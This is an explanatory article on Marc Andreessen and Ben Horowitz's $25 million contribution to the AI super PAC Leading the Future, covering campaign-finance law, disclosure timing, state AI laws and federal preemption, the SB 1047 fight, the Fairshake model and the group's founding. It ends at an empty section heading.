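# Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's $25 million contribution to Leading the Future

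## Super PACs, venture capital and the dispute over state AI laws

On 11 February 2026, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), gave $25 million to Leading the Future (LTF), a political committee that wants a single set of light national rules for artificial intelligence in place of state laws. The contribution became public on 15 April, when LTF filed its quarterly report of donors and spending with the US Federal Election Commission (FEC). Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026) reported it that evening, less than seven months before the November congressional elections.

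### How a super PAC works

In the 2026 elections, US law let an individual give a candidate for Congress up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Leading the Future can accept $25 million because it is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

Two court rulings in 2010 made contributions of this size possible. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court ruled that preventing corruption does not justify limits on independent expenditures, which are payments for messages that urge a vote for or against a named candidate and are made without any campaign's involvement. In March, the federal appeals court in Washington decided *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a case about a nonprofit association that planned to use individuals' donations only to buy election advertisements.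 The law then limited each donor to giving such a group $5,000 a year, according to the FEC's (2010) summary of the case. The judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can a donation to a group that only spends independently, and they struck down the cap for such groups. Later that year, FEC advisory opinions allowed these groups to accept unlimited corporate and union money as well, PBS reported. Under the old cap, Andreessen and Horowitz together could have given Leading the Future at most $10,000 a year.

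The appeals court upheld the disclosure requirements because the public has an interest in knowing who pays for speech about a candidate. A super PAC can therefore accept unlimited donations but must name its donors.

This arrangement depends on the super PAC's spending being independent of candidates. Under the FEC's *Coordinated communications*, an advertisement that a committee makes in consultation with a candidate, or at the candidate's suggestion, counts as a contribution to that candidate and is subject to the ordinary limits. An advertisement counts as coordinated only if it meets all three parts of the FEC's test, which cover who paid, what the advertisement is about, and what contact took place between payer and campaign. A super PAC's advertisement can therefore meet the first two parts and still count as independent, as long as it does not meet the third.

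Super PACs can still signal to candidates in public. LTF's leaders have announced that they will judge candidates by their commitment to a national AI framework, and any candidate can respond by taking a position without contacting LTF. The Campaign Legal Center, in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), cites such effects to argue that the courts' 2010 reasoning was wrong, because the mere presence or absence of super PAC money can determine who mounts a viable campaign and how the winner later votes. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the technology industry, argued more narrowly in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* that one junior member of Congress matters little to AI law, but a visible win or loss warns every other candidate. The courts do not treat influence as corruption, which *Citizens United* limits to the exchange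 of money for official acts. Objections to LTF's legal form therefore largely depend on rejecting that definition, and they apply equally to super PACs of every persuasion.

### When a gift becomes public

Political committees must name their donors, but how soon they do so depends on their filing schedule. In an election year they may choose to report monthly or quarterly, according to the FEC's *2026 Quarterly reports*. LTF reports quarterly. Its first-quarter report covered the period to 31 March and was due on 15 April, so a donation made on 11 February could go undisclosed for 63 days. A monthly filer would have had to disclose it by 20 March.

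The wait for disclosure can be much longer in a year without federal elections, when committees on the quarterly schedule report only at the end of July and the end of January. Leading the Future (LTF) was formed in mid-August 2025, just after the July date. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the last months of 2025 shows an earlier $25 million from a16z, dated 22 August. LTF filed that report on 30 January, five months after the money arrived. The launch publicity had already named a16z as a backer, but until the filing outsiders could not see how much had actually come in.

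The FEC asks quarterly filers for an extra report shortly before an election if they have put money into it that they have not yet disclosed. LTF's April report covers the whole period from 1 January, so the group filed no such report before the March primaries in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois. This is probably because LTF funds other committees that buy advertisements rather than buying them itself.

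The reporting calendar has a second gap around election day. The last report before the vote of 3 November 2026 covered money received up to 14 October, and the next was not due until 3 December, so a donor who gave on 15 October could stay unnamed until a month after the vote. Committees must report large independent expenditures, such as advertising, within one or two days, so their spending can appear in the records before their receipts. On 1 December, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed $2.51 million of advertising by Building the Future, a late addition to the LTF network, but no receipts, because its figures for receipts stopped at 30 September.

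A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may do some political work as long as politics is not its main purpose, and it usually never has to name its donors. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) describes one on the other side of the AI dispute, Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. One of its leaders, the former congressman Brad Carson, put its cash at more than $50 million in April 2026. The only publicly known donor was the AI developer Anthropic, which had announced its own gift of $20 million, so the source of at least $30 million was not public. Leading the Future also has a 501(c)(4), and if Andreessen and Horowitz had given their money to that group, it would not have had to name them in any filing.

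### What a venture capital firm does

A venture capital firm invests money from pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families in young companies. These investors commit their money to a fund, usually for about ten years. The firm's partners use it to buy minority stakes in many start-ups, and the fund gets cash back when a start-up goes public or a larger company buys it. The partners typically charge a yearly fee of around 2% of the fund and keep about 20% of the gains. Most start-ups return little, so a fund's result depends on a few very large successes.

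Forbes put a16z's stake in Cursor, a maker of AI coding software, at 10%. In June 2026 SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in shares. At that price, a 10% stake is worth $6 billion. With the customary 20% share of profits, the partners' cut would be roughly $1.2 billion before subtracting 20% of what the stake cost, or close to fifty times the $25 million gift in February.

Andreessen and Horowitz opened their firm in 2009 with a fund of $300 million. It raised $15 billion for new funds in January 2026, the month before the contribution, and by March it managed at least $90 billion and listed more than a thousand companies as past or present investments. The Campaign Legal Center names a16z and Sequoia as the major venture firms in AI. The firm holds stakes in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the French developer Mistral AI. In 2025 it led the $2 billion first round of Thinking Machines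 Lab, which former OpenAI staff founded, and it has backed the synthetic-voice company ElevenLabs through several rounds. Its holdings range from one of the largest AI developers to companies with a handful of staff, so a single AI law can affect the firm through many of its investments.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for the first quarter lists A16Z Capital Management LLC as the source of the contribution and attributes half to Andreessen and half to Horowitz. It does not list the investors in a16z's funds as donors.

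### Preemption and the state laws at issue

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The Constitution makes federal law supreme, and Congress decides how far a given statute reaches. It can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. LTF wants something close to a ceiling. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a campaign-finance project that White runs, describes the aim as a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules, such as those on consumer protection and liability.

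The state law that has drawn the most political spending is New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who co-sponsored it, ran for Congress in 2026 and became LTF's main target. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 similarly requires developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, instead required companies that build or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Lawmakers later delayed its start date.

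The argument for preemption is that fifty states could write fifty different AI laws. An early advertisement against Bores warned of a "chaotic patchwork" that would crush innovation, and LTF's leaders argue that light national rules matter for the economy and for competition with China. The concern about differing state laws has some merit for a start-up that sells in every state and has no legal department. It applies more to Colorado's law, which covers companies that use AI without developing it, than to the New York and California laws, which have largely the same requirements. California also exempts small developers from its heaviest requirements.

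Opponents of federal preemption mostly object to what would replace state laws, rather than defending fifty rulebooks as an ideal. Anthropic, explaining its gift to Public First Action, said the group opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress "without adequate federal safeguards". The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of large technology companies, went further on the day of the April filing and called preemption a ban on laws that protect children and workers. It also said voters favour state AI laws by two to one, though its statement cited no poll.

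The disagreement would shrink if Congress had a detailed federal standard to consider, because each side could then compare it with the state laws it would replace. Congress had no such standard in June 2026. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology-industry group Chamber of Progress, said in the Michigan Public story that he saw interest in federal standards but little effort to write them before the elections. According to the same story, most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, which neither party can supply alone. An industry that wants a federal AI law therefore needs support from both Democrats and Republicans, and LTF's structure reflects that need.

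### The Leading the Future network

LTF launched in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to back candidates of both parties in national and state elections. Two political professionals run it, one from each party. Zac Moffatt worked at the Republican National Committee, founded the digital campaign firm Targeted Victory and served on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and then chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, the governor of New York. Vlasto had also been chief spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, on which LTF is modelled.

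Several other committees operate under the parent committee, LTF. The sums below are what LTF transferred to them between its launch and the end of June 2026.

| Body | Legal form | Task | Received from LTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Federal super PAC | Advertising in support of Democrats, and against Democrats who favour stricter rules | $20 million |
| American Mission | Federal super PAC | Advertising in support of Republicans | $20 million |
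| American Mission Florida | State committee | Florida politics, including the race for governor | $3 million |
| Build American AI | 501(c)(4) | Issue campaigns against stricter AI rules | $500,000 |
| Building the Future | Federal super PAC, active from October 2026 | Support for candidates who favour data centres | None reported |

Leading the Future holds donors' money and releases it in instalments to its affiliated committees, which buy advertisements and report them under their own names. It reported sending $5 million each to its two federal arms, Think Big and American Mission, on 24 February 2026, thirteen days after the a16z money came in, and $3 million to the Florida committee on 4 March. It had sent the federal arms the same amounts in December. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that each received a further $10 million in the second quarter.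 As of early June 2026, Transformer counted no independent expenditures by Leading the Future itself.

Leading the Future already held $39 million when the year began, so nobody can match Andreessen and Horowitz's February contribution to a particular advertisement. Spending can be traced only to the group's combined funds.

The stages also make it somewhat harder for voters to trace the donors. A New Yorker who looks up Think Big in the FEC's records will find Leading the Future listed as its main source of money, and has to open that committee's report to find a16z. Citation Needed argues that this layering obscures where the money came from. That seems a little strong for the federal super PACs, since one more search turns up the names, but it is a fair description of Build American AI. The $500,000 it received from LTF is public only because a super PAC has to report what it pays out,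 and there is no such record of whatever the nonprofit raised elsewhere.

Critics have found LTF's spending harder to trace than its funding. In the first quarter LTF paid about $279,000 of its $352,000 in running costs to one company, Prusik Partners LLC, for strategy, communications, management and legal work. The Tech Oversight Project complained that this arrangement hides who the consultants are. In May 2026 a watchdog group filed a related complaint with the FEC, alleging that super PACs in the network had evaded disclosure rules by paying through shell companies.

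## How Andreessen Horowitz came to fund elections, 2023 to mid-2025

In December 2023, after running their firm for fourteen years, Andreessen and Horowitz announced that it would back political candidates. They gave their reasons in three texts on the firm's website. The first, from October 2023, was a general defence of technology, and the last, from July 2024, included a list of policies to defeat.

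### The founders' political writings

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that an economy can grow by adding people, using more natural resources or improving its technology. Populations in developed countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. He also believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", so in his view slowing technology down harms nearly everyone. He argues that AI could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics, and he calls the deaths that any delay would cause "a form of murder".

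This reasoning counts the deaths that delay would cause but not those that AI might cause, which are what Andreessen's opponents worry about. He does not weigh their case, and lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the names of a sixty-year campaign of demoralisation, though he adds that his enemies are bad ideas and not bad people. His enemies also include monopolies and regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to their own advantage. Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, disagreed the next day. Andreessen's denial is hard to accept because he names bureaucracy and central planning as enemies, although the manifesto endorsed no candidate.

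Two months later, Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* that the firm would support candidates for the first time, describing it as "non-partisan, one issue voters". It would back anyone who favoured an optimistic future built on technology and oppose anyone who wanted to choke off technology. He wrote that startups needed representation in Washington because Big Tech already had it and was using it to protect its monopolies. Horowitz supported some regulation, praising the internet rules of the 1990s and asking for clear rules on cryptocurrency. He wanted AI systems to obey society's laws, but without limits on research methods or on FLOPs, the arithmetic operations used to measure how much computing goes into training a model. The firm's policy staff have kept to this distinction between regulating the use of AI and regulating its development.

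Andreessen and Horowitz turned the announcement into a programme in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024). They argue that dominant companies lobby for rules that new competitors cannot afford, and that startups, which they call "Little Tech", lose these fights because they do not show up in Washington the way big companies do. Their complaints include investigations of blockchain companies, pressure on banks to drop certain startups, regulators stopping large companies from buying startups, and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains (increases in the value of assets not yet sold).

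The last two complaints fit the interests of venture investors at least as well as those of startups. Strict merger control blocks one of the two main ways a venture fund cashes out its investments. Selling startups to Big Tech also strengthens the companies that Little Tech is supposed to challenge. The firm's founders could plausibly answer that investors would fund fewer startups without the prospect of a sale. But a critical essay in Tech Policy Press, published a week after Horowitz's post, had already described the firm's political aim as nearly untaxed venture gains and nearly unregulated portfolios. The tax complaint of July 2024 made the claim about taxes look better founded than it had in December 2023.

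The founders also promised to judge politicians "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues". Within two weeks they had turned publicly against President Joe Biden. Fortune (2024) reported that Horowitz feared a second Biden term could put the United States on the path of Argentina. Massoglia (2025) reported in *Money in Politics Roundup* that the two men gave $70 million to cryptocurrency super PACs in the 2024 election cycle and $7 million to Right for America, a group supporting Donald Trump. Most of this money fits the promise, because Fairshake, the largest of the crypto groups, backed candidates of both parties. The $7 million fits it less well, because even a donor who chooses a presidential candidate on technology policy alone is helping to elect someone who will govern on every other issue.

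### The startup-cost argument

The firm's economic case against state AI laws is about the cost of complying with them, and Matt Perault, its head of AI policy, has made it in the most detail. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) writes that a large platform may employ hundreds or thousands of lawyers and can assign a few of them to a new state law, while some startups do not have even one full-time lawyer. If the law also requires changes to the product, the startup has to take engineers away from building it. It has to repeat this work for each additional state with its own rules. Perault expects fewer startups to survive and users to turn to foreign products, possibly Chinese ones.

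Suppose that complying with one state's law costs any company $200,000 a year. A startup with $4 million in revenue would spend 5% of it on compliance, and a company with $40 billion would spend 0.0005%. If ten states passed laws that each required separate work, the startup's share would rise to 50% and the large company's to 0.005%. In general, the share of revenue spent on compliance is nF/R, where n is the number of sets of rules, F is the fixed cost of complying with each and R is the company's revenue.

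The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how large F and n are. Perault gives no estimate of what a state AI law costs a startup. In a later article, a16z counts more than 1,000 AI proposals in one year's state legislative sessions, but a proposal costs a startup little unless it becomes law. Two states that require the same report also do not double the work, so n should count only rules that differ. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) complain in *The Evidence Gap* that judges "almost never have the data" to weigh a state law's costs against its benefits. The firm has the same difficulty when it asks Congress to override state laws because of their costs.

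Even if the costs are high, the argument supports a single set of rules but doesn't show how strict they should be. A strict federal law would end the patchwork of state laws and could still burden startups heavily. To justify light rules, a16z needs a further premise, such as Andreessen's claim that slowing AI causes deaths, and that premise is much more contested than the cost calculation.

Many state laws also exempt small developers, which lowers F for the companies in Perault's example. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025) gives the firm's reply that lawmakers often draw the line in the wrong place. Some bills exempt models that cost less than a certain amount to train, but it is unclear which costs count if a developer spends $10 million refining a model and relies on earlier work that cost another company $40 million. Appenzeller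 and Perault put the final training run for one small model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek at under $1,000, and all the research behind it, including Meta's, at close to $1 billion. Limits based on computing power go out of date as computers improve. They prefer exemptions based on revenue, because a company with high revenue can afford lawyers.

This is a good objection to cost thresholds, but making it means conceding that a well-designed exemption would work. California's 2025 law already uses a revenue threshold of $500 million, so the dispute there is mostly about the level. Appenzeller and Perault consider a Colorado proposal of $5 million too low, but think a Texas proposal of $100 billion would probably still separate startups from large companies. The Texas threshold would have exempted OpenAI, the best-known AI developer in a16z's portfolio, because its 2025 revenue was far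 below $100 billion.

The firm's allies continued to object after New York made concessions to small developers. The American Innovators Network, a startup coalition whose partners include a16z, issued its *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill. The network's director welcomed Hochul's amendments for small companies but complained that the law still added to the patchwork of state laws. The complaint has some merit, because even an exempt startup must confirm in each state that it is exempt, though doing so costs far less than compliance.

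The firm's stakes in OpenAI and other well-funded developers weaken its claim to represent small companies against large ones. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* quotes submissions to the White House from early 2025 in which OpenAI, Meta, Google and a16z all sought federal preemption of state AI laws. Perault said on a Lawfare podcast that the firm wants a level playing field and no special favours for startups, which does not address its interest in the larger companies. His essay partly answers the objection by saying that large platforms also dislike the patchwork of state laws but can afford to comply with it. The cost argument can therefore hold even though large companies want preemption too. Horowitz's claim that Big Tech's interests are often at odds with a good future for technology is harder to apply here, because Big Tech and a16z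 wanted the same law.

Other critics look at what the firm's smaller companies sell. *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026) presents a survey by The Midas Project, a watchdog group, of 18 a16z investments that the group believes have exploited weak consumer protection. One of them, Doublespeed, received $1 million from an a16z programme in October 2025. It runs thousands of fake social media accounts from racks of phones so that AI-generated advertising appears to come from real people. The list also includes AI companion apps, gambling platforms and financial companies. A16z did not respond to Johnston's request for comment.

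The survey shows that some of the firm's companies would lose business under stricter rules. It doesn't show that the whole portfolio depends on lax rules, because The Midas Project chose the 18 companies for their notoriety from a far larger portfolio. Perault's essay offers a partial reply, since his proposal would let states enforce their existing consumer protection laws against AI companies. But Johnston's complaint is that companies design products around the gaps in those laws, and enforcing the laws as written would not close the gaps.

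### The campaign against SB 1047

In 2024 the firm used the startup-cost argument against SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced in February. The bill applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have had to test for catastrophic risks before release and be able to shut down any model still in their possession. In a letter to a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator on 1 July, Wiener (2024) pointed out that the large laboratories had already promised this testing, and accused both firms of "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". a16z (2024) replied on 2 August with a long legal letter.

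Wiener and the firm disagreed most directly about whether the bill covered startups. Wiener maintained that the $100 million threshold excluded them. A16z replied that early-stage AI startups routinely exceeded it and that several of its own companies had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. Companies with that much money seem very different from startups that cannot afford a lawyer, although a16z argued in its letter that even well-funded startups spend most of their cash on computing. A16z also warned that the bill could cover companies that only adapted someone else's model, regardless of how much they spent. But in the same letter it gave the threshold for such fine-tuning as 3 × 10^25 operations, and named only three existing models that had reached that level in their entire training.

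The dispute over criminal penalties was closer. SB 1047 required developers to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury. Y Combinator claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener rightly called this false, because perjury requires a deliberate lie. The a16z letter argued more narrowly that company officers would have to swear to judgments about uncertain risks, and that their lawyers would advise them to list every conceivable danger. This concern does not depend on Y Combinator's false claim, because fear of prosecution can change behavior even when prosecution is very unlikely.

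Some of the firm's other claims were much weaker. Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that a16z said the bill would make developers prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. The text at the time required "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean certainty. A16z also argued that the shutdown rule would end open-source AI, in which developers publish their models for others to run and modify. Wiener had amended the bill to clarify that the rule did not apply to copies outside the developer's control. Both claims were wrong about the bill's text. Lovely calls them lies, but the evidence does not quite settle whether the firm intended to deceive. The firm did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

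Besides writing letters, a16z hired one of Governor Gavin Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist and urged voters to contact their representatives, Lovely reports. The National Venture Capital Association, the industry's trade body, sent its own letter opposing the bill, which warned of harm to innovation and to California's economy (NVCA, 2024). OpenAI and the Democratic congresswoman Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill. Elon Musk supported it, and the State Assembly passed it by 49 votes to 15 in late August, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024).

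Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Brice (2024), in *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation conversation anymore*, later called the firm's campaign a "winning crusade", but Newsom's stated reason for the veto was nearly the opposite of the complaint a16z had stressed. The firm had argued that the bill would catch startups, while Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might prove equally dangerous. He also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed the lighter law on frontier models.

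Part of Newsom's veto message resembles the firm's position. He criticised SB 1047 for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting, and a16z had long argued for regulating how people use AI. The firm's lobbying may have influenced him on this point, but he may also have reached it independently or preferred to give a reason other than industry pressure. A trade body, an AI laboratory and senior members of his own party also opposed the bill, so nobody can credit the veto to a16z alone.

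### The Fairshake model in 2024

The founders spent much more on elections than the firm spent on lobbying. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, counts $6.24 million in lobbying by a16z from 2023 to 2025, less than a tenth of what Andreessen and Horowitz gave to crypto super PACs for the 2024 elections alone. Fairshake, the main recipient, raised $170 million, according to Newsio (2024). It worked alongside Defend American Jobs, which supported Republicans, and Protect Progress, which supported Democrats. The Washington Times (2024) described their purpose as helping the industry's friends and removing its opponents, whichever party controlled Congress.

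Fairshake targeted only a few opponents, but spent heavily to defeat them. In California's Senate primary in March 2024, it spent $10 million against the Democratic congresswoman Katie Porter (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*). Its next major target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and wanted stricter rules for cryptocurrency. Defend American Jobs spent $40.1 million supporting his Republican challenger, Bernie Moreno. Sludge (2024) found that nearly all of it paid for advertising between 13 August and 12 September.

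In other races the network supported candidates who had voted with the industry or seemed likely to. Massoglia lists $10 million each for two Democrats running for the Senate, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona. The network also spent many smaller sums on sitting members of the House. Fairshake spent nearly $2 million on Steven Horsford, a Democratic congressman from Nevada who had voted for several of the industry's bills.

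The advertisements for Horsford praised him for bringing union jobs to Nevada and capping the price of insulin at $35 a month. Only the legally required line naming Fairshake gave viewers a way to connect them with cryptocurrency. The advertisements against Porter did not mention cryptocurrency either. This makes sense if few people vote on cryptocurrency, because an advertisement about insulin or a candidate's character is more likely to change a vote, and politicians can still find out who paid for it and why.

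Fairshake also kept money in reserve. By October 2025 it held $141 million, which Massoglia notes was more than its whole network had spent on the 2024 elections. A legislator thinking about voting against the industry could see how much Fairshake might spend in response more than a year before the next election.

Attacking politicians can damage relations with people the industry needs. Ron Conway, a venture investor and Democratic donor who had given Fairshake $500,000, broke with the group in August 2024 over its $12 million of advertising for Moreno. Moore (2025) reports in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that the group bought the ads just before Conway was due to meet Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic Senate majority leader, about crypto legislation. The industry wanted votes from both parties, but defeating Brown could cost Schumer his majority.

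Porter lost her primary, and Brown lost his seat to Moreno. According to BizFocusHub, Fairshake's preferred candidates won all but three of the general-election races it entered. Common Dreams reported that a Fairshake spokesman took credit for Moreno's victory. When Porter blamed billionaires for her defeat, Josh Vlasto, then Fairshake's spokesman, thanked her for giving Fairshake the credit.

The evidence that the money decided these races is much weaker. Porter finished third, about 16 points behind the Republican Steve Garvey, who took the second place on the November ballot, and $10 million is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The money is more likely to have decided Brown's race, because he lost by less than four points. But Trump carried Ohio by about eleven, so Brown had already run well ahead of his party's presidential candidate and needed still more Trump voters to win. The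 race was also the most expensive Senate contest in Ohio's history, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one group's advertising.

Fairshake's overall win rate is even weaker evidence of its influence, because a super PAC that supports many likely winners will have an excellent record even if its advertisements change no votes. A fairer test would compare races that Fairshake entered with similar races that it stayed out of. Even without such a test, other legislators can become cautious if they believe Brown lost his seat because he opposed the industry, and Fairshake had good reason to encourage that belief.

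### The 2025 moratorium

The firm's main AI fight moved to Congress in 2025. In February, Perault raised the possibility of a temporary moratorium on state AI rules, an option a bipartisan House task force had discussed. In April, a16z and Y Combinator launched the American Innovators Network with several AI companies, according to Axios (2025). The network's leader, Vanessa Day, was a vice president at Targeted Victory, the firm of Zac Moffatt, who later co-led LTF.

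That spring, the House passed a version of Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate can pass a budget bill like this one with a simple majority instead of 60 votes, but every provision must relate directly to the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal funding, so that states that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

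The two parties disagreed about how much money was at stake. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support for Commerce Committee's AI Provision*, Cruz's side described an optional new AI programme worth $500 million. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that the wording still put $42 billion in broadband grants at risk. A state could easily give up a share of $500 million, but if Cantwell was right, a poor or rural state would have had little choice but to accept the moratorium.

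The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* names "A16z and Marc Andreessen" along with Google, Meta, the US Chamber of Commerce and General Catalyst, another venture capital firm. The American Innovators Network promised to mobilise supporters in all 50 states. On 26 June, the venture industry's trade body, the NVCA, wrote to the Senate majority leader, John Thune, declaring "strong support" for the full ten years (NVCA, 2025). Venture capital was therefore not publicly divided on this question, even if a16z was its most prominent campaigner.

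Opposition came from both parties. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general objected, as did the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from Cantwell's side of the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz negotiated a compromise with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and said it would protect children and creative artists. Blackburn then withdrew her support, citing problems with the language. Cruz told reporters that the compromise could have "passed easily" with her backing, PBS reported.

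On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. The only senator who voted to keep it was Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina (Insurance Journal, 2025). The margin understates support for the idea, because Cruz, the moratorium's sponsor, must have been among the 99, and other Republicans had little reason to defend a provision he had abandoned. The failure of the compromise is a better measure of that support. Republicans controlled both chambers and the procedure required only a simple majority, but the moratorium's supporters could not unite their own party behind it.

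Until then, a16z had opposed state AI laws through letters, lobbyists and a startup coalition. Its founders had spent most of their election money on the fight over cryptocurrency, and no senator who voted that day had yet faced an AI super PAC as large as Fairshake.

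## The founding of Leading the Future and the $50 million pledge, August 2025 to January 2026

Leading the Future was founded on 15 August 2025, six weeks after the Senate vote. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at a16z, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had held talks beforehand. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Lehane took part in "initial conversations earlier in the year" about the need for AI policies that suited the industry. It is unclear from that wording whether anyone was planning a super PAC before the moratorium failed.

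Lehane had earlier directed much of the political work of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange and major Fairshake donor, and was one of the strategists who helped launch Fairshake. Besides his support, the new group had funding from a16z, one of Fairshake's largest donors, and was co-led by Josh Vlasto, Fairshake's spokesman.

### The launch and its backers

Vlasto and Zac Moffatt announced the group on 25 August. Their announcement, carried by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), cited "more than $100 million in initial funding already committed". It listed five backers: a16z, Greg and Anna Brockman, the investor Ron Conway of SV Angel, Joe Lonsdale of the venture firm 8VC, and the AI search company Perplexity. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, and Lonsdale co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir. LTF would start work in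 New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, and its nonprofit arm would publish scorecards rating legislators.

Three of the five backers were venture investors, which makes the launch look like a venture capital project, but their contributions were very unequal. Conway gave $500,000 in October 2025, according to Citation Needed. That was 1% of what Andreessen and Horowitz had promised, and the same amount he had given Fairshake before he broke with it. Moore took Conway's return as a sign that he had made peace with a16z's founders for the sake of AI.

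### Two pledges of $50 million

Massoglia reported in October 2025 that Andreessen and Horowitz had together pledged $50 million and the Brockmans another $50 million. These pledges account for nearly all of the "more than $100 million" in the announcement, so four people were supplying most of the money for what LTF called a coalition of leading AI companies. Andreessen and Horowitz had a long record of political giving, but the Brockmans had never given on anything like this scale.

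Both pairs paid half of their pledges in 2025. Citation Needed lists $12.5 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz on 22 August, three days before the launch, and from Greg and Anna Brockman on 12 September. LTF later said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that its year-end filing showed $50.8 million.

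The $25 million that a16z's founders gave on 11 February 2026 was the remaining half of their $50 million pledge. That total had been public for about six months when the gift appeared in the April filing. The gift is therefore poor evidence that anything in early 2026 had alarmed Andreessen and Horowitz or that they had decided to spend more.

Andreessen and Horowitz could still have kept the money, because a political pledge of this kind is only a promise. Of the two large pledges to LTF, only a16z's was paid in full. LTF had said the Brockmans would also pay in two instalments, and in February 2026 it told the New York Times that their second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, but it never came. In June, Brockman told OpenAI staff that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible about how much LTF had distracted them, according to *Greg Brockman backs out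 of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). He had described the first donation as personal, but employees had criticised it as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation.

### What LTF wants

In the launch announcement, Moffatt and Vlasto set out broad aims for LTF: economic growth "for working people", faster development of AI and American leadership over China. They said they would oppose policies that "stifle innovation", help China gain superiority in AI or make it harder to bring the technology's benefits into the world, as well as the politicians behind those policies. Almost any rule makes something harder for some company, so LTF's leaders could choose their opponents freely under these criteria.

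Moffatt and Vlasto were more combative in a separate statement to the Wall Street Journal, which Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes. They described "a vast force" that wanted to slow AI down, keep American workers from benefiting and "erect a patchwork of regulation". McCune wrote on X that the wrong policies could cost the country its economic strength and national security.

In November 2025, LTF launched a $10 million campaign for a national AI law that would override state laws. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) quotes Nathan Leamer, head of LTF's nonprofit, Build American AI, on "broad public demand" for action by Congress. By the end of June 2026, the super PAC had given Build American AI only $500,000. If the nonprofit paid for the campaign and spent the full $10 million, nearly all of that money came from donors it does not have to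 name.

The August 2025 announcement did not mention children. By summer 2026, both LTF and its opponents at Public First supported some online protections for them, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

### Whether LTF opposes AI regulation

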